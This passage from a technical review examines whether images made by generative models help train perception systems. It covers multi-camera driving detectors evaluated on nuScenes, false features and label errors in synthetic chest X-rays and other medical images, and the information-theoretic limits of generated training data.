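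Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SubjectDrive*, tested whether more generated data would improve detection further. With Panacea, increasing the number of generated samples from 23,000 to 69,000 left mAP unchanged at 37.1. They attribute this to a lack of variety, because cars generated from the same annotation looked nearly alike. Their own generator also takes reference pictures of vehicles, some from a separate dataset of car photographs. With 69,000 samples from this generator, mAP reached 38.1, slightly higher than the 37.8 they got with 93,000 extra real images.

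Zeng and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair. Earlier studies, they write, usually pretrained the detector on generated scenes and then fine-tuned it on real ones, which gave it twice as many epochs, or passes through a training set, as the detector trained only on real data. In an equal-budget comparison, where the real-only detector also gets the doubled training, the results look quite different:

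| Training data, doubled training | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 38.4 | 50.4 |
| Real and Panacea | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | 38.7 | 50.6 |

Training twice as long on real images raised mAP by 3.9 points, more than either Panacea or SubjectDrive had appeared to add. This suggests that developers who used those generators would have done at least as well by training longer on the real images they already had.

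The objection depends on the training schedule the earlier studies used. Zeng and colleagues probably copied the scores for Panacea and SubjectDrive from the original papers instead of retraining the detectors, because the scores match to the decimal. Wen and colleagues give the detector's image size, batch size and learning rate, but not its number of epochs. That number clearly matters, since the paper that introduced StreamPETR, *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023), used 24 epochs for its internal comparisons and 60 when comparing the detector with others.

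WorldSplat's mAP of 38.5 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The paper reports following Panacea's experimental setup but doesn't state the training length. If that setup included the doubled training, the result should be compared with the real-only 38.4, which leaves a gain of 0.1 in mAP and a loss of 0.3 in NDS. Otherwise, the gain of 4.0 stands. Doubled training seems more likely, since Panacea is one of the studies that Zeng and colleagues criticise for this schedule, and several people worked on both WorldSplat and Dream4Drive. Until the training length is known, the gain of 4.0 should not count as evidence that generated scenes help more than extra training.

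Comparisons at equal training budgets do not answer every question, however. A developer with a fixed set of real recordings and enough computing power would train until the score stopped rising, then want to know whether generated scenes could raise it further. The longest training runs are the most informative about this.

### What 420 inserted samples achieved

Zeng and colleagues made 70 videos by inserting one object from each of the ten nuScenes categories, one at a time, into each of seven real scenes. They took six moments from each video, which gave 420 samples, or 1.5% of the 28,130 real ones. Making them took under three hours, including about five minutes of human work. Adding so few samples barely lengthens an epoch, so detectors trained for the same number of epochs get nearly the same amount of training with or without them.

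The researchers also tried plain pasting, in which they projected the 3D models onto the real frames without using the generator. These are the mAP scores at a resolution of 512 by 768 pixels:

| Training length | Real only | Objects pasted in | Objects rendered by the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

At the single training length, pasting alone gives 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained in mAP. At the triple length, pasting no longer helps, but the generator's version still adds 1.4 points, so the single-length results alone understate how much realistic appearance matters. Pasted objects may mostly teach the detector things it would also learn from more passes through the real images. For a developer who trains for long enough, realistic shadows, reflections and lighting seem to be necessary for any gain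 in mAP.

Pasting kept one advantage at the triple length, where it reduced the average error in objects' orientation by 15%, slightly more than the generator did. Zeng and colleagues think this is because a pasted object lines up perfectly with its box. A generator may turn the object slightly while redrawing it, which makes its label a little less exact.

The gain of 4.6 points at the single training length is surprisingly large for so few samples. The real-only detector was probably far from fully trained, since doubling its training added 6.1 points. The gain of 1.4 points at the triple length is a better guide to the method's benefit. Repeating the experiment with two other random sets of scenes gave 44.3 and 44.5, so the choice of scenes made little difference. But Zeng and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the real-only detector, whose score could also vary by chance.

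Using 35 scenes of the same kind instead of seven lowered mAP at the triple length from 44.5 to 43.6, still just above the real-only score. Adding 420 restyled copies of the original samples, showing conditions such as rain or night, raised mAP to 44.8. Variety mattered more than the amount of data, as in the SubjectDrive experiments.

### Which objects, and where

The 1.4-point gain is an average over ten categories, and the effect varied between them. The table shows average precision, multiplied by 100, at the triple training length.

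| Category | Real only | With 420 generated samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 36.7 | 40.8 | +4.1 |
| Trailer | 15.4 | 19.0 | +3.6 |
| Construction vehicle | 13.2 | 16.4 | +3.2 |
| Truck | 36.2 | 37.7 | +1.5 |
| Pedestrian | 48.8 | 50.1 | +1.3 |
| Car | 62.7 | 63.9 | +1.2 |
| Motorcycle | 43.6 | 44.6 | +1.0 |
| Traffic cone | 65.6 | 65.4 | −0.2 |
| Barrier | 63.2 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| Bicycle | 45.4 | 43.9 | −1.5 |

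Buses, trailers and construction vehicles account for more than four-fifths of the net gain. The detector trained only on real data performed worst on trailers and construction vehicles, so those two categories had the most room to improve.

Detection of bicycles got worse, as it did with Panacea's scenes. According to the supplement to *Panacea* (2024), the score for bicycles fell from 32.9 to 31.1 while the other nine categories improved. This could be chance, because bicycle detection improved in the two shorter Dream4Drive runs. But cyclists are among the people a driving system most needs to detect, and a developer who checked only the average would miss the decline.

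The distance of the inserted object also affected detection. At the single training length, inserting distant objects gave an mAP of 40.5, compared with 40.3 for objects at middle distance and 39.7 for close ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a close object blocks the camera's view of others, and that detectors have more to learn about distant objects because these are harder to detect.

Inserting objects on the left of the car gave a score of 40.2, compared with 39.8 for the right, and the gap in NDS was larger (51.6 and 50.7). The researchers suggest that training on the left helps more in the validation scenes because most vehicles in the dataset appear on that side. If so, the score partly measures how closely the inserted objects match the usual traffic in nuScenes. A vehicle cutting in from the right could be just as dangerous, but training on it would raise the score less.

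### New layouts and new places

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a generator adds little when it only redraws layouts already in the detector's training data. An earlier experiment in *PerLDiff* (2024), which used layouts from outside the training set, fits this conclusion. *PerLDiff* added either the real images from the nuScenes validation scenes or generated versions of them to the training data, then tested on a third set of real scenes. For the detector BEVFormer, the real images raised mAP by 3.2 points and the generated ones by about 2.7. For StreamPETR, the gains were 3.1 and about 1.2.

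With BEVFormer, the generated images brought more than four-fifths of the benefit of real ones. Much of what a detector learns from a new scene may come from how the objects are arranged, which a generator can turn into usable pictures. But the layouts came from real drives that people had recorded and annotated. A developer who has such annotations usually has the real images too, so the method saves money only if the layouts come from a cheaper source, such as a simulator.

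*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) builds a digital copy of a particular area and uses a generator to turn scenes from a simulator into realistic images. It then tests detectors on real images from that area. The detector DETR3D reached an mAP of 40.0 after training on real images from other places, and 51.0 after training on those images plus generated scenes of the target area and a second generated set. Training on real images of the target area gave 48.8. For PETR, another detector, the corresponding scores were 50.6, 55.8 and 55.2.

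Generated scenes therefore helped to adapt the detectors to a new place, but they were not better than real images of it. The highest score came from training on three datasets together, while the detector trained on local real images used only one. With generated scenes alone, DETR3D scored 45.5, below the score for local real images. The benefit was also much larger for distant objects. DETR3D improved from 23.6 to 33.6 on objects 30 to 50 metres away, but only from 84.3 to 84.7 on those within 15 metres. This agrees with Dream4Drive's finding that inserting distant objects helps most.

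### Lidar, weather and light

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A detector that combines lidar with cameras needs training scenes in which the two agree. For example, if the video shows a van, laser points should fall on its sides. *Genesis* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) generates multi-camera video and lidar together, linking them through a shared internal representation, and reports that the generated data helps with 3D detection and segmentation. Longer training could explain any such gain unless a comparison with equal training budgets rules it out.

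Generators are particularly attractive for bad weather and poor light because developers can't control when it snows. Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2025, keeps the map and boxes of a recorded scene and changes the text prompt to produce the same traffic in snow, fog or at night. NVIDIA's researchers report that adding these videos to the training data improves the detection of lanes and objects. However, a reused box is correct only if a real camera could still see the object, and dense fog would hide a distant car.

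*DriveGEN* (2025) applies a similar idea to single training images, adding versions with snow, fog or a sandstorm. Part of its evaluation uses KITTI-C, a set of real driving photographs with weather and other disturbances added by software. Good results on KITTI-C show that a detector works better in simulated fog, but real fog may look different. In the Dream4Drive experiments, restyling for weather and time of day added a modest 0.3 points at triple the training length. However, the test used ordinary nuScenes scenes, so any improvement in bad weather would have had little effect on the score.

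### Use in industry

Car and technology companies are closely involved in this research. Xiaomi's electric-car division took part in WorldSplat and Dream4Drive, and the Chinese companies MEGVII and Mach Drive took part in Panacea and SubjectDrive. All four papers measure detection on nuScenes rather than on the companies' own cars, and they don't report how much generated data goes into the systems now on the road.

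Simulation is a more visible commercial use of generated driving scenes than training, and Waymo offers its generator for simulation. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) also generates scenes for simulation, specifically closed-loop simulation, in which the scene responds to what the simulated car does. A scene that is useful for such testing may not be useful for training, and vice versa.

Some researchers now choose what to generate based on the detector's weaknesses. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), for example, uses feedback from the perception model to choose the next round of training scenes. This could be a better use of a generator than redrawing a whole dataset, provided the feedback includes the situations that matter for safety.

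### What an average over nuScenes misses

The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, or 50 minutes of driving in Boston and Singapore. An event that happens once in a thousand hours of driving is almost certainly not in it.

Dangerous situations barely affect the average even when the test set includes them. Suppose that 1% of the pedestrians in a test set are stepping into the car's path. A detector that misses all of them loses about one point of average precision for pedestrians. Pedestrians are one of ten categories, so mAP falls by about 0.1, which is no more than the difference between two of Dream4Drive's randomly chosen sets of scenes. Generated scenes that completely fixed this failure would therefore raise mAP by only about 0.1, and a detector can gain 1.4 points without finding any of these pedestrians.

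NDS can be even more misleading. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues used Panacea to extend single real images into short videos, then trained a multi-frame detector on them. It had a higher NDS than a single-frame detector trained on the real images (40.1 versus 34.3) but a lower mAP (26.3 versus 28.6). Nearly all of the NDS gain came from better estimates of velocity, which is hard to estimate from a single frame.

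The validation scenes also favour training data that resembles them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that mAP fell when they used 35 edited scenes because too many unusual examples dilute the ordinary ones. Detection got worse in ordinary traffic, but the same training might still have improved it in unusual traffic, which their test could not have detected. Similarly, inserting objects close to the car improved the average least, but the average does not reflect that the car has the least time to react to obstacles just ahead.

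Researchers can already generate scenes of these events. Zeng and colleagues show imminent collisions and cars following too closely, and *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* includes a preliminary example that changes an ordinary car into one that overtakes and stops. To test whether training on such scenes helps, a developer would need real recordings of similar events, kept out of the training data and scored separately from everyday traffic.

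## What false features do generators produce, and what do models learn from them?

Generators add unrequested findings, such as an enlarged heart, and omit requested ones, such as a nodule. They also leave faint textures that a scanner or camera would not produce. A model trained on such images may be trained on wrong labels, learn associations that don't hold in real patients, or learn to recognise the generator's output instead of the disease. Several studies measure how often radiologists find these errors in X-rays, but few measure how the errors affect a diagnostic or driving model. The most direct experiments use photographs of birds and aircraft.

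### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucinations in medical devices*, by FDA researchers Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), defines a hallucination as a plausible error. The paper calls a hallucination impactful if it makes a device perform worse and benign if it has no significant effect. Streaks on a CT scan caused by incomplete measurements can also do harm, but they are not hallucinations, because a radiologist can see them and trace them to the machine.

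A generated image often depicts no real person, so Granstedt and colleagues compare it with the anatomy that the training data represents. Real photographs of the retina show one optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so a generated eye with two discs is wrong. Another of their examples is a chest X-ray with a medical device in an unexpected place. A missing feature can also be a hallucination. A clear lung is plausible, but it is an error if the prompt specified a nodule.

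Whether an error is plausible depends on the observer, who Granstedt and colleagues say can be an expert, an untrained user or an algorithm. An ophthalmologist would notice a second optic disc at once, while someone who had never seen a retina might not. But in Gallée's (2025) *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact*, experts shown pairs of real and generated lung nodules became less accurate at picking the real one as image quality rose.

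The downstream model is the most important observer of training images. It learns anatomy only from its training data, so it has little basis for rejecting a second optic disc. The extra disc might not affect a model that looks for bleeding in the retina, but it could cause errors in one that measures the disc to detect glaucoma. A model may also respond to an error that no person can see, such as a slightly wrong texture, if the error appears in thousands of images. Granstedt and colleagues caution that less plausible errors are not necessarily less harmful.

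### Blending separate kinds of image

One cause of hallucinations is that a diffusion model can blend things that are always separate in its training data. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, using single numbers instead of images. They drew 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves with peaks, called modes, at 1, 2 and 3. Each curve had a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and used it to generate 100 million new ones.

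Some of the new numbers fell between the peaks. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest peak. Only about two in a billion draws from the real distribution would land even six standard deviations away.

The error arises late in the denoising, when the sampler has to settle on one peak. Suppose the current value is *x*, and the remaining noise has standard deviation *s*. Considering only the peaks at 1 and 2, the probability that *x* came from the upper one is

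$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(x-1.5)/(\sigma^2+s^2)\big)}$$

where σ is the width of each peak. If σ and *s* are both 0.05, this probability rises from 2% at *x* = 1.48 to 98% at *x* = 1.52. The ideal denoiser therefore switches abruptly from one peak to the other. Aithal and colleagues found that the network learned a gentler slope, so a value near the middle got a guess between the peaks and could stay there. When they replaced the network's estimate with the exact mathematical answer, no in-between numbers appeared.

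More training data and more denoising steps made the in-between numbers rarer. They were also rarer between peaks that were further apart.

The same thing seems to happen with images. Aithal and colleagues trained a generator on simple pictures that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of the pictures it produced had two of the same shape. The blending happened in the network's internal representation of the pictures, not in the pixels. When they trained each new generator on the previous one's output, the share of such pictures grew rapidly. Another generator, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with six to eight fingers. An eye with two optic discs looks like the same kind of error, but these experiments didn't include medical images.

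### Matching the mix of cases in the data

A generator can also add or remove disease because it is trained to match a whole set of images. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* using CycleGAN, a GAN that converts one kind of image into another. They converted brain scans from FLAIR to T1, two MRI settings that show tissue differently. CycleGAN doesn't need both versions of the same scan because its second network only checks whether the output looks like the target set.

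The researchers trained a generator to convert FLAIR brain scans, half of which showed a tumour, into T1 scans. They varied the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. When none had a tumour, the generator learned to erase tumours, because a converted scan with one would have stood out. When all of them had tumours, it drew tumours into healthy brains. A separate classifier, which was right 80% of the time on real scans, found more tumours in the converted scans as the share in the T1 training scans rose. A model trained to reproduce each patient's own T1 scan pixel by pixel was the least affected, although it too failed on tumours if its training set had none.

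Cohen and colleagues warned against using converted scans for diagnosis but did not want to discourage their use as training data. But if the conversion erases a tumour and the developer keeps the scan's original label, the training data will include a healthy-looking brain labelled as having a tumour.

The diffusion models used for chest X-rays are not normally trained against a second network, so this experiment can't show how often they make the same error. But they also learn which features tend to occur together, and this can have a similar result.

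### What the prompt leaves open

A prompt for one finding doesn't control the rest of the image. In the X-ray editing study by Cooke and colleagues, a radiologist and a radiology resident assessed 800 edited images between them. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense because heart disease often causes the fluid. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other findings, and oedema appeared in half of those edited to show a nodule. The researchers acknowledge that some findings occurred together more often than expected.

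General-purpose image generators show the same problem. Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a chest X-ray with a pleural effusion, without specifying a side. Both put the fluid on the right. For an abdominal scan of a patient after colon cancer surgery, both added surgical clips or staples that the prompt hadn't mentioned. If every effusion in a training set were on the right, a downstream model might learn that fluid belongs there. These single examples show only that such errors exist.

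### Images that don't match the prompt

A generated X-ray may lack the finding it was meant to show. In a study by Cooke and colleagues, nodules appeared in only 70% of the images meant to show them, emphysema (a disease that destroys the lungs' air sacs) in 76%, and the six other findings in 89% to 99%. The two readers gave inconsistent results for nodules and emphysema, and the study included no real X-rays for comparison, so some of the nodules counted as missing may have been present but hard to see.

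In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) asked three radiologists whether each real or generated X-ray matched its label. RoentGen produced the generated images from prompts such as "Pleural effusion" or "No pleural effusion". The table shows how often the radiologists agreed with the label.

| Finding | Labelled present: real | Labelled present: generated | Labelled absent: real | Labelled absent: generated |
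|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | 48% | 92% | 63% | 22% |
| Enlarged heart outline | 85% | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| Lung opacity | 42% | 27% | 93% | 62% |
| Pleural effusion | 70% | 83% | 95% | 98% |

Prompts for pleural effusion worked well, but the radiologists usually saw atelectasis whether the prompt requested or excluded it. They agreed that it was absent in only 22% of the images made with "No atelectasis", compared with 63% of the real X-rays labelled that way. Perhaps the word "atelectasis" affected the images and the "No" had little effect. Schuit and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

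The radiologists saw small images, 256 pixels on each side, and recognised lung opacity in only 42% of the real cases and 27% of the generated ones. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the readers and the format, so the 73% of generated opacities that went unrecognised can't all be counted as hallucinations. The gap of 15 percentage points between real and generated images is a better guide, although each percentage is based on only about 20 images.

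Newer generators follow the text more closely. Ji and colleagues had two radiologists rate how well generated X-rays matched 150 reports, on a scale from −2 (complete mismatch) to 2 (perfect match). ChexGen averaged 1.41 with one radiologist and 0.49 with the other, while the older RoentGen averaged 0.73 and −0.14. Both radiologists rated ChexGen higher, by about 0.65 points, but their average scores for the same generator differed by about 0.9 points.

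### Errors in driving scenes

In driving scenes, a generator may leave the road empty where a bounding box specifies a cyclist, add a parked car that has no box, or draw the same van differently in two camera views. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's generator, lists disappearing objects, distorted shapes and sudden changes over time among the faults to screen for. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), on detecting vehicles, also describes extra vehicles, hidden parts filled in by guesswork, and vehicles merged with other objects.

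Measured rates of false features are harder to find for driving images than for X-rays. The errors should be easier to count in one respect, because a person can usually tell whether a bounding box contains a cyclist without medical training.

### Wrong labels

When a generated image doesn't show what its prompt specified, the downstream model gets a wrong label. Suppose a developer has 100 real X-rays with a nodule and adds 1,000 generated ones, of which 10% show no nodule. If all the real labels are correct, 100 of the 1,100 images in the positive class are now mislabelled, or about 9%. In general, with *R* real images, *G* generated ones and an error rate *e* among the generated ones, the share is

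$$\frac{eG}{R+G}$$

Adding only 100 generated images would reduce it to 5%. Adding 1,000 would raise it to 27% if the error rate were 30%, as in the X-rays that Cooke and colleagues edited.

Suppose the training set also has 1,100 correctly labelled X-rays without a nodule. Then 100 of the 1,200 X-rays without a nodule are labelled "nodule". If nothing else distinguishes those 100, the best prediction for any X-ray without a nodule is a probability of about 8% instead of 0%. This need not reduce the AUROC, because an X-ray with a nodule can still get a higher score than one without. But it could cause false alarms at a low threshold.

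The damage would be worse if the errors were systematic. The generator may omit small, faint nodules more often than large ones, because small findings contribute little to its training error. A model trained on its images would then see many large nodules, but the images meant to show faint ones would show ordinary lungs.

An object detector learns opposite mistakes from missing and extra objects. Training rewards it for reporting a cyclist wherever the labels include a cyclist's box. If the generator left the road in that box empty, the detector learns to infer cyclists from the background. If the generator adds a car that has no box, training counts detecting it as a false alarm, and the detector learns to ignore similar cars.

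The studies that measured how often generated X-rays match their prompts showed that mislabelled images are common for some findings, but they did not measure how much those images reduce the accuracy of models trained on them. Schuit and colleagues didn't train a downstream model, and Cooke and colleagues left nodules and emphysema out of theirs because the generator had produced them so unreliably.

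### False associations

Even if every label is correct, generated images may contain combinations of features that mislead a model trained on them. Cooke and colleagues observed this in a trained diagnostic model. They first tested four existing models by adding one disease to a normal X-ray and checking whether the predictions for other diseases rose. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one model's predictions for every other disease tested. Some of that rise could have been correct, since the edits often introduced other findings, but the researchers conclude that all four models probably treated one disease as a sign of others.

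They then trained a new model on both real X-rays and edited versions, which largely removed the problem. AUC rose by 3–19% in internal tests, and by 1–11% for five of the six diseases in external tests. However, the model now tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. The researchers attribute this to having added only one disease to each image, and suggest adding several at once. If their labels listed only the requested disease, the unrequested enlarged hearts would have added to this underestimation, because the model would have learned to treat an enlarged heart beside another disease as normal.

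The experiment supports both sides, because the edited images weakened a false association that the model would otherwise have learned from images of real patients, but they also introduced a smaller one.

*SAGE* (2026) isolates the generator's effect more clearly, using a dataset called Waterbirds. Most of its waterbirds appear in front of water and most of its landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst, was 73.2% with real images alone. Adding images from an ordinary version of Stable Diffusion, prompted with only the type of bird, lowered it to 70.5%. The generator presumably put most birds in their usual surroundings, which would have reinforced the association between bird and background.

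The researchers then retrained the generator on the dataset and had it produce unusual combinations more often. With as many generated images as real ones, accuracy in the worst group rose to 77.5%. With a quarter as many generated images as real ones, it was 65.9%, well below the result for real images alone, so better images did not help at every ratio. The experiment shows that a generator can strengthen or weaken a false association depending on how developers train and prompt it.

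### Generator traces

A generator can leave a trace in its images, such as a particular fine texture, that scanners and cameras don't. The trace is most dangerous when it predicts the label. Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, warn about training sets in which one class is generated and the other is real. A classifier trained on such a set may learn to tell generated images from real ones instead of learning to tell the classes apart.

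In the nodule example, 1,000 of the 1,100 positive images come from the generator and none of the negative ones do. A model could identify 91% of the positives, with no false alarms, by recognising the trace and ignoring the lungs. This kind of feature, called a shortcut, would fail completely in a hospital, where no patient's X-ray carries the trace. The 100 generated chests without a nodule make the model more likely to learn the shortcut, because the trace is the only thing they reliably share with the other generated positives.

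Developers can reduce this risk by adding generated images to both classes in the same proportion. That may not be enough, because the traces a generator leaves can depend on the prompt. Schuit and colleagues also asked their radiologists to tell generated X-rays from real ones. Overall, the radiologists did no better than chance when they gave an answer. But they were right 80% of the time about images made with the prompt "No lung opacity", because many of those images cut off part of the lungs. A model trained on such images could learn to treat cropped lungs as a sign of clear lungs. Prompts for a heart of normal size also produced some images with unusually dark areas. The study did not test whether a model would learn these differences.

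*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) tested how a generator's artefacts affect training by adding them to real photographs in increasing amounts. Any amount lowered classifiers' accuracy at telling aircraft models apart, but accuracy on the broader categories of ImageNet barely changed until the artefacts were fairly strong. Diagnosis might be as sensitive as aircraft recognition, since it also often depends on small details. Artefacts explain only part of the problem, because real photographs with strong artefacts still trained better classifiers than fully generated images did.

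In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) investigated which differences between generated and real images harm training. They trained classifiers on images from 13 generators and tested them on real photographs. One type of classifier saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches, which contain texture but almost no overall shape. Another saw only depth maps, which contain shape but no texture. The performance gap between training on generated and real images was much narrower for the classifiers that used shape. Fine detail also suffered more than coarse structure. This suggests that a generated X-ray could have a convincing heart and ribs but the wrong lung texture, which matters for many diagnoses. But the experiment used everyday objects and general-purpose generators, so it can't establish whether this happens with X-rays.

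Medical evidence is less direct. In *Is Synthetic Image Augmentation Useful for Imbalanced Classification Problems?* (2025), researchers training a model to detect abnormal cell division added generated images only to the abnormal class, which is the arrangement Wimmer and colleagues warn about. The model trained on real images alone had a slightly higher AUROC, while the one trained with generated images had slightly higher specificity. A model that partly relied on a generator trace would be less likely to call a real cell abnormal, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. The result fits that explanation, but the differences are small enough to have other causes. The researchers advise care to avoid introducing artefacts, and describe an ensemble trained only on real images.

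Thalhammer and colleagues checked their lung-clot models for shortcuts with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Grad-CAM can reveal that a model relies on the edge of the scan instead of the arteries. It is less useful when the model relies on a false texture that the generator left in the arteries, because the highlighted area would still be the correct one.

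### Finding and removing false features

Some methods look for signs of hallucination while the generator is producing an image. Aithal and colleagues found that the denoising network's predictions of the finished image usually settle towards the end, but keep changing for many hallucinated images. They therefore discard images whose late predictions have high variance. On the simple datasets, this removed about 95% of hallucinations and kept at least 95% of good images. On images of hands, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of good images.

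If 100 of 1,000 generated images were hallucinated and the filter worked as well as it did on hands, it would leave 749 images, 20 of them hallucinated, reducing the hallucinated share from 10% to 2.7%. It would also discard 171 good images, which is acceptable if replacements are easy to generate and the discarded images are not mostly the unusual cases.

This filter would probably not catch an X-ray that lacks the nodule its prompt asked for. It detects images unlike the training data, whether or not they match their prompts. A clear chest is a common kind of X-ray, so the generator's guesses could easily converge on one.

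Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RODS*, try to correct hallucinations instead of discarding them. Their sampler tests whether small changes to the current image would sharply alter the denoising, and takes a more cautious step if so. On images of faces, animals and hands, it detected over 70% of hallucinated images and corrected over 25%, leaving most uncorrected. They suggest a more sensitive threshold for medical imaging. This would also flag more good images, but they report that unnecessary corrections didn't reduce image quality.

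Other methods use knowledge of anatomy. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at the FDA for mammograms. The method traces the outline of the breast and measures how sharply the line turns. A nipple normally produces one sharp turn, so more than one suggests an error. An algorithm trained on outlines from real patients then ranks the generated images by how unusual they are. Those ranked most unusual included breasts with several nipples.

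The rankings agreed well with the judgement of three imaging scientists, with an AUC of 0.97 for images from a diffusion model and 0.91 for images from a GAN. The test used only 30 images from each generator, and a third of them came from the most unusual 1%, which made it easier than screening a typical batch. The method also ignores the tissue inside the outline, where a tumour would be. When Deshpande and colleagues applied it to real mammograms, the most unusual ones included breasts where surgical scars may have changed the outline. A strict filter could therefore remove realistic images of patients with uncommon anatomy. The researchers did not study whether the errors affect diagnosis.

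Developers can use a classifier to check whether a generated image matches its label. *Aiding Medical Diagnosis through Image Synthesis and Classification* (2025) does this for images of colorectal tissue, with a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator. This can catch obvious mismatches, but the two models may share mistakes. If both learned from the dataset to associate a disease with an irrelevant feature, the classifier will accept images that show the feature without the disease. It may also reject correctly labeled images in which the signs of disease are faint.

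*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to reject faulty driving scenes. The model is told to look for obvious visual faults, such as an object that disappears, but not to check whether each bounding box contains the right object, so a scene in which a cyclist never appeared might pass. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, the researchers instead ran a separate detector on the generated images to draw new boxes, then corrected its mistakes by eye. They also removed images with visible artefacts. They reasonably warn that such artefacts can teach a detector features that don't exist in the real world, but this warning isn't a measurement of the damage.

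Experts can review the images too, but they often disagree. In *Reliable or Risky?*, by Alblwi, Wang and colleagues, three radiologists classified breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. Their majority vote had a recall of 0.84 on 31 generated images and 0.80 on 10 real ones, so the generated images were no harder to recognise. For the malignant cases, real and generated together, their agreement was barely better than chance. One radiologist's rejection of a generated tumour would therefore be weak evidence that the image was wrong. Review also affects published rates of realism. For *GazeVaLM* (2026), a radiologist removed images with serious distortions before the reader test, so the remaining images are better than the generator's raw output.

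Software that detects generated images could in principle find traces left by the generator before a downstream model learns them. But *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) cites work in which such detectors rejected many authentic medical images and performed poorly on images from unfamiliar generators. A batch of images that passes may still contain traces that the detector missed.

Removing unusual images can also fail to improve the downstream model. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026), researchers filtered GAN-generated scans to keep those with the most typical features, then added one to the training data for every real scan. This still did not reliably improve a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They suggest that generated scans with slightly different features blurred the boundaries between tumour types.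 They recommend checking that a filter's criterion suits both the generator and the downstream classifier.

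## When does the gap between generated and real images outweigh the benefit?

A generator trained only on the perception model's own training images adds no new observations of patients or roads. Its output can still improve the model, mostly when real images are scarce and the generated ones accurately reproduce the features that matter for the task. When a model already has plenty of real data, even a small gap between generated and real images can reduce its performance more than the extra images improve it.

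### Where new information can come from

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sets the limit. Let *W* be what a developer wants to know about patients in general, *D* the real training set, and *S* the images from a generator trained on *D* alone. Then

$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a training set has X-rays of ten patients with a pneumothorax, a generator can turn them into a million X-rays, but everything those images reveal about a pneumothorax still comes from ten patients.

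The inequality limits how much information the images contain, but not how well a downstream model uses it. A network rarely extracts everything from its training set, and generated images can help it extract more. Every generator has built-in assumptions about images, which let it fill in plausible cases between the real examples. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a generator trained on fewer than 100 images per class can capture a horse's shape or the texture of a frog's skin, even if its pictures are poor. Generating more images of a rare class can also help by giving that class more weight in training, although repeating the real images has a similar effect.

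Other information, such as the web photographs and radiologists' reports that RoentGen-v2 learned from, comes from outside the downstream model's training set. People can also add information by drawing new masks, correcting labels or choosing 3D objects to insert into a street scene, as in Dream4Drive.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a generator can help without outside information by training diffusion models from scratch on the same images as the classifier. They then compared adding generated images with adding more real ones. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell microscope images, adding four generated images per real one raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%, which removed about a third of the errors.

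Generated images usually became less useful as more were added. The researchers fitted a formula to the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Starting from 5,000 real images, it implies that about 6,700 generated images would help as much as 5,000 more real ones, but matching 10,000 more real ones would take about 24,000. The formulas are rough. The one for blood cells implies that 3,300 generated images could replace 6,000 real ones, which contradicts the researchers' statement that it always takes more generated images than real ones.

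### Using the generator's training data directly

If a generator was trained on outside data, a developer could train on the relevant part of that data instead of on generated images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* compared these options using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion captioned web images. For each of five recognition tasks, the researchers built one training set from generated images and another from real images of the same classes found in LAION-2B. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a general-purpose vision model also trained on LAION-2B, on each set.

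Generated images helped most in classifying aircraft models, where 139,000 of them raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%. The same number of retrieved real images raised it to 82.7%, and 15,000 retrieved images did about as well as 500,000 generated ones. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks. Adding generated aircraft images to the retrieved ones lowered accuracy.

A study that credits a pretrained generator with an improvement should therefore include this comparison. Without it, the study cannot rule out that the improvement came from the web photographs in the generator's training data, and that training on those photographs directly might have helped more.

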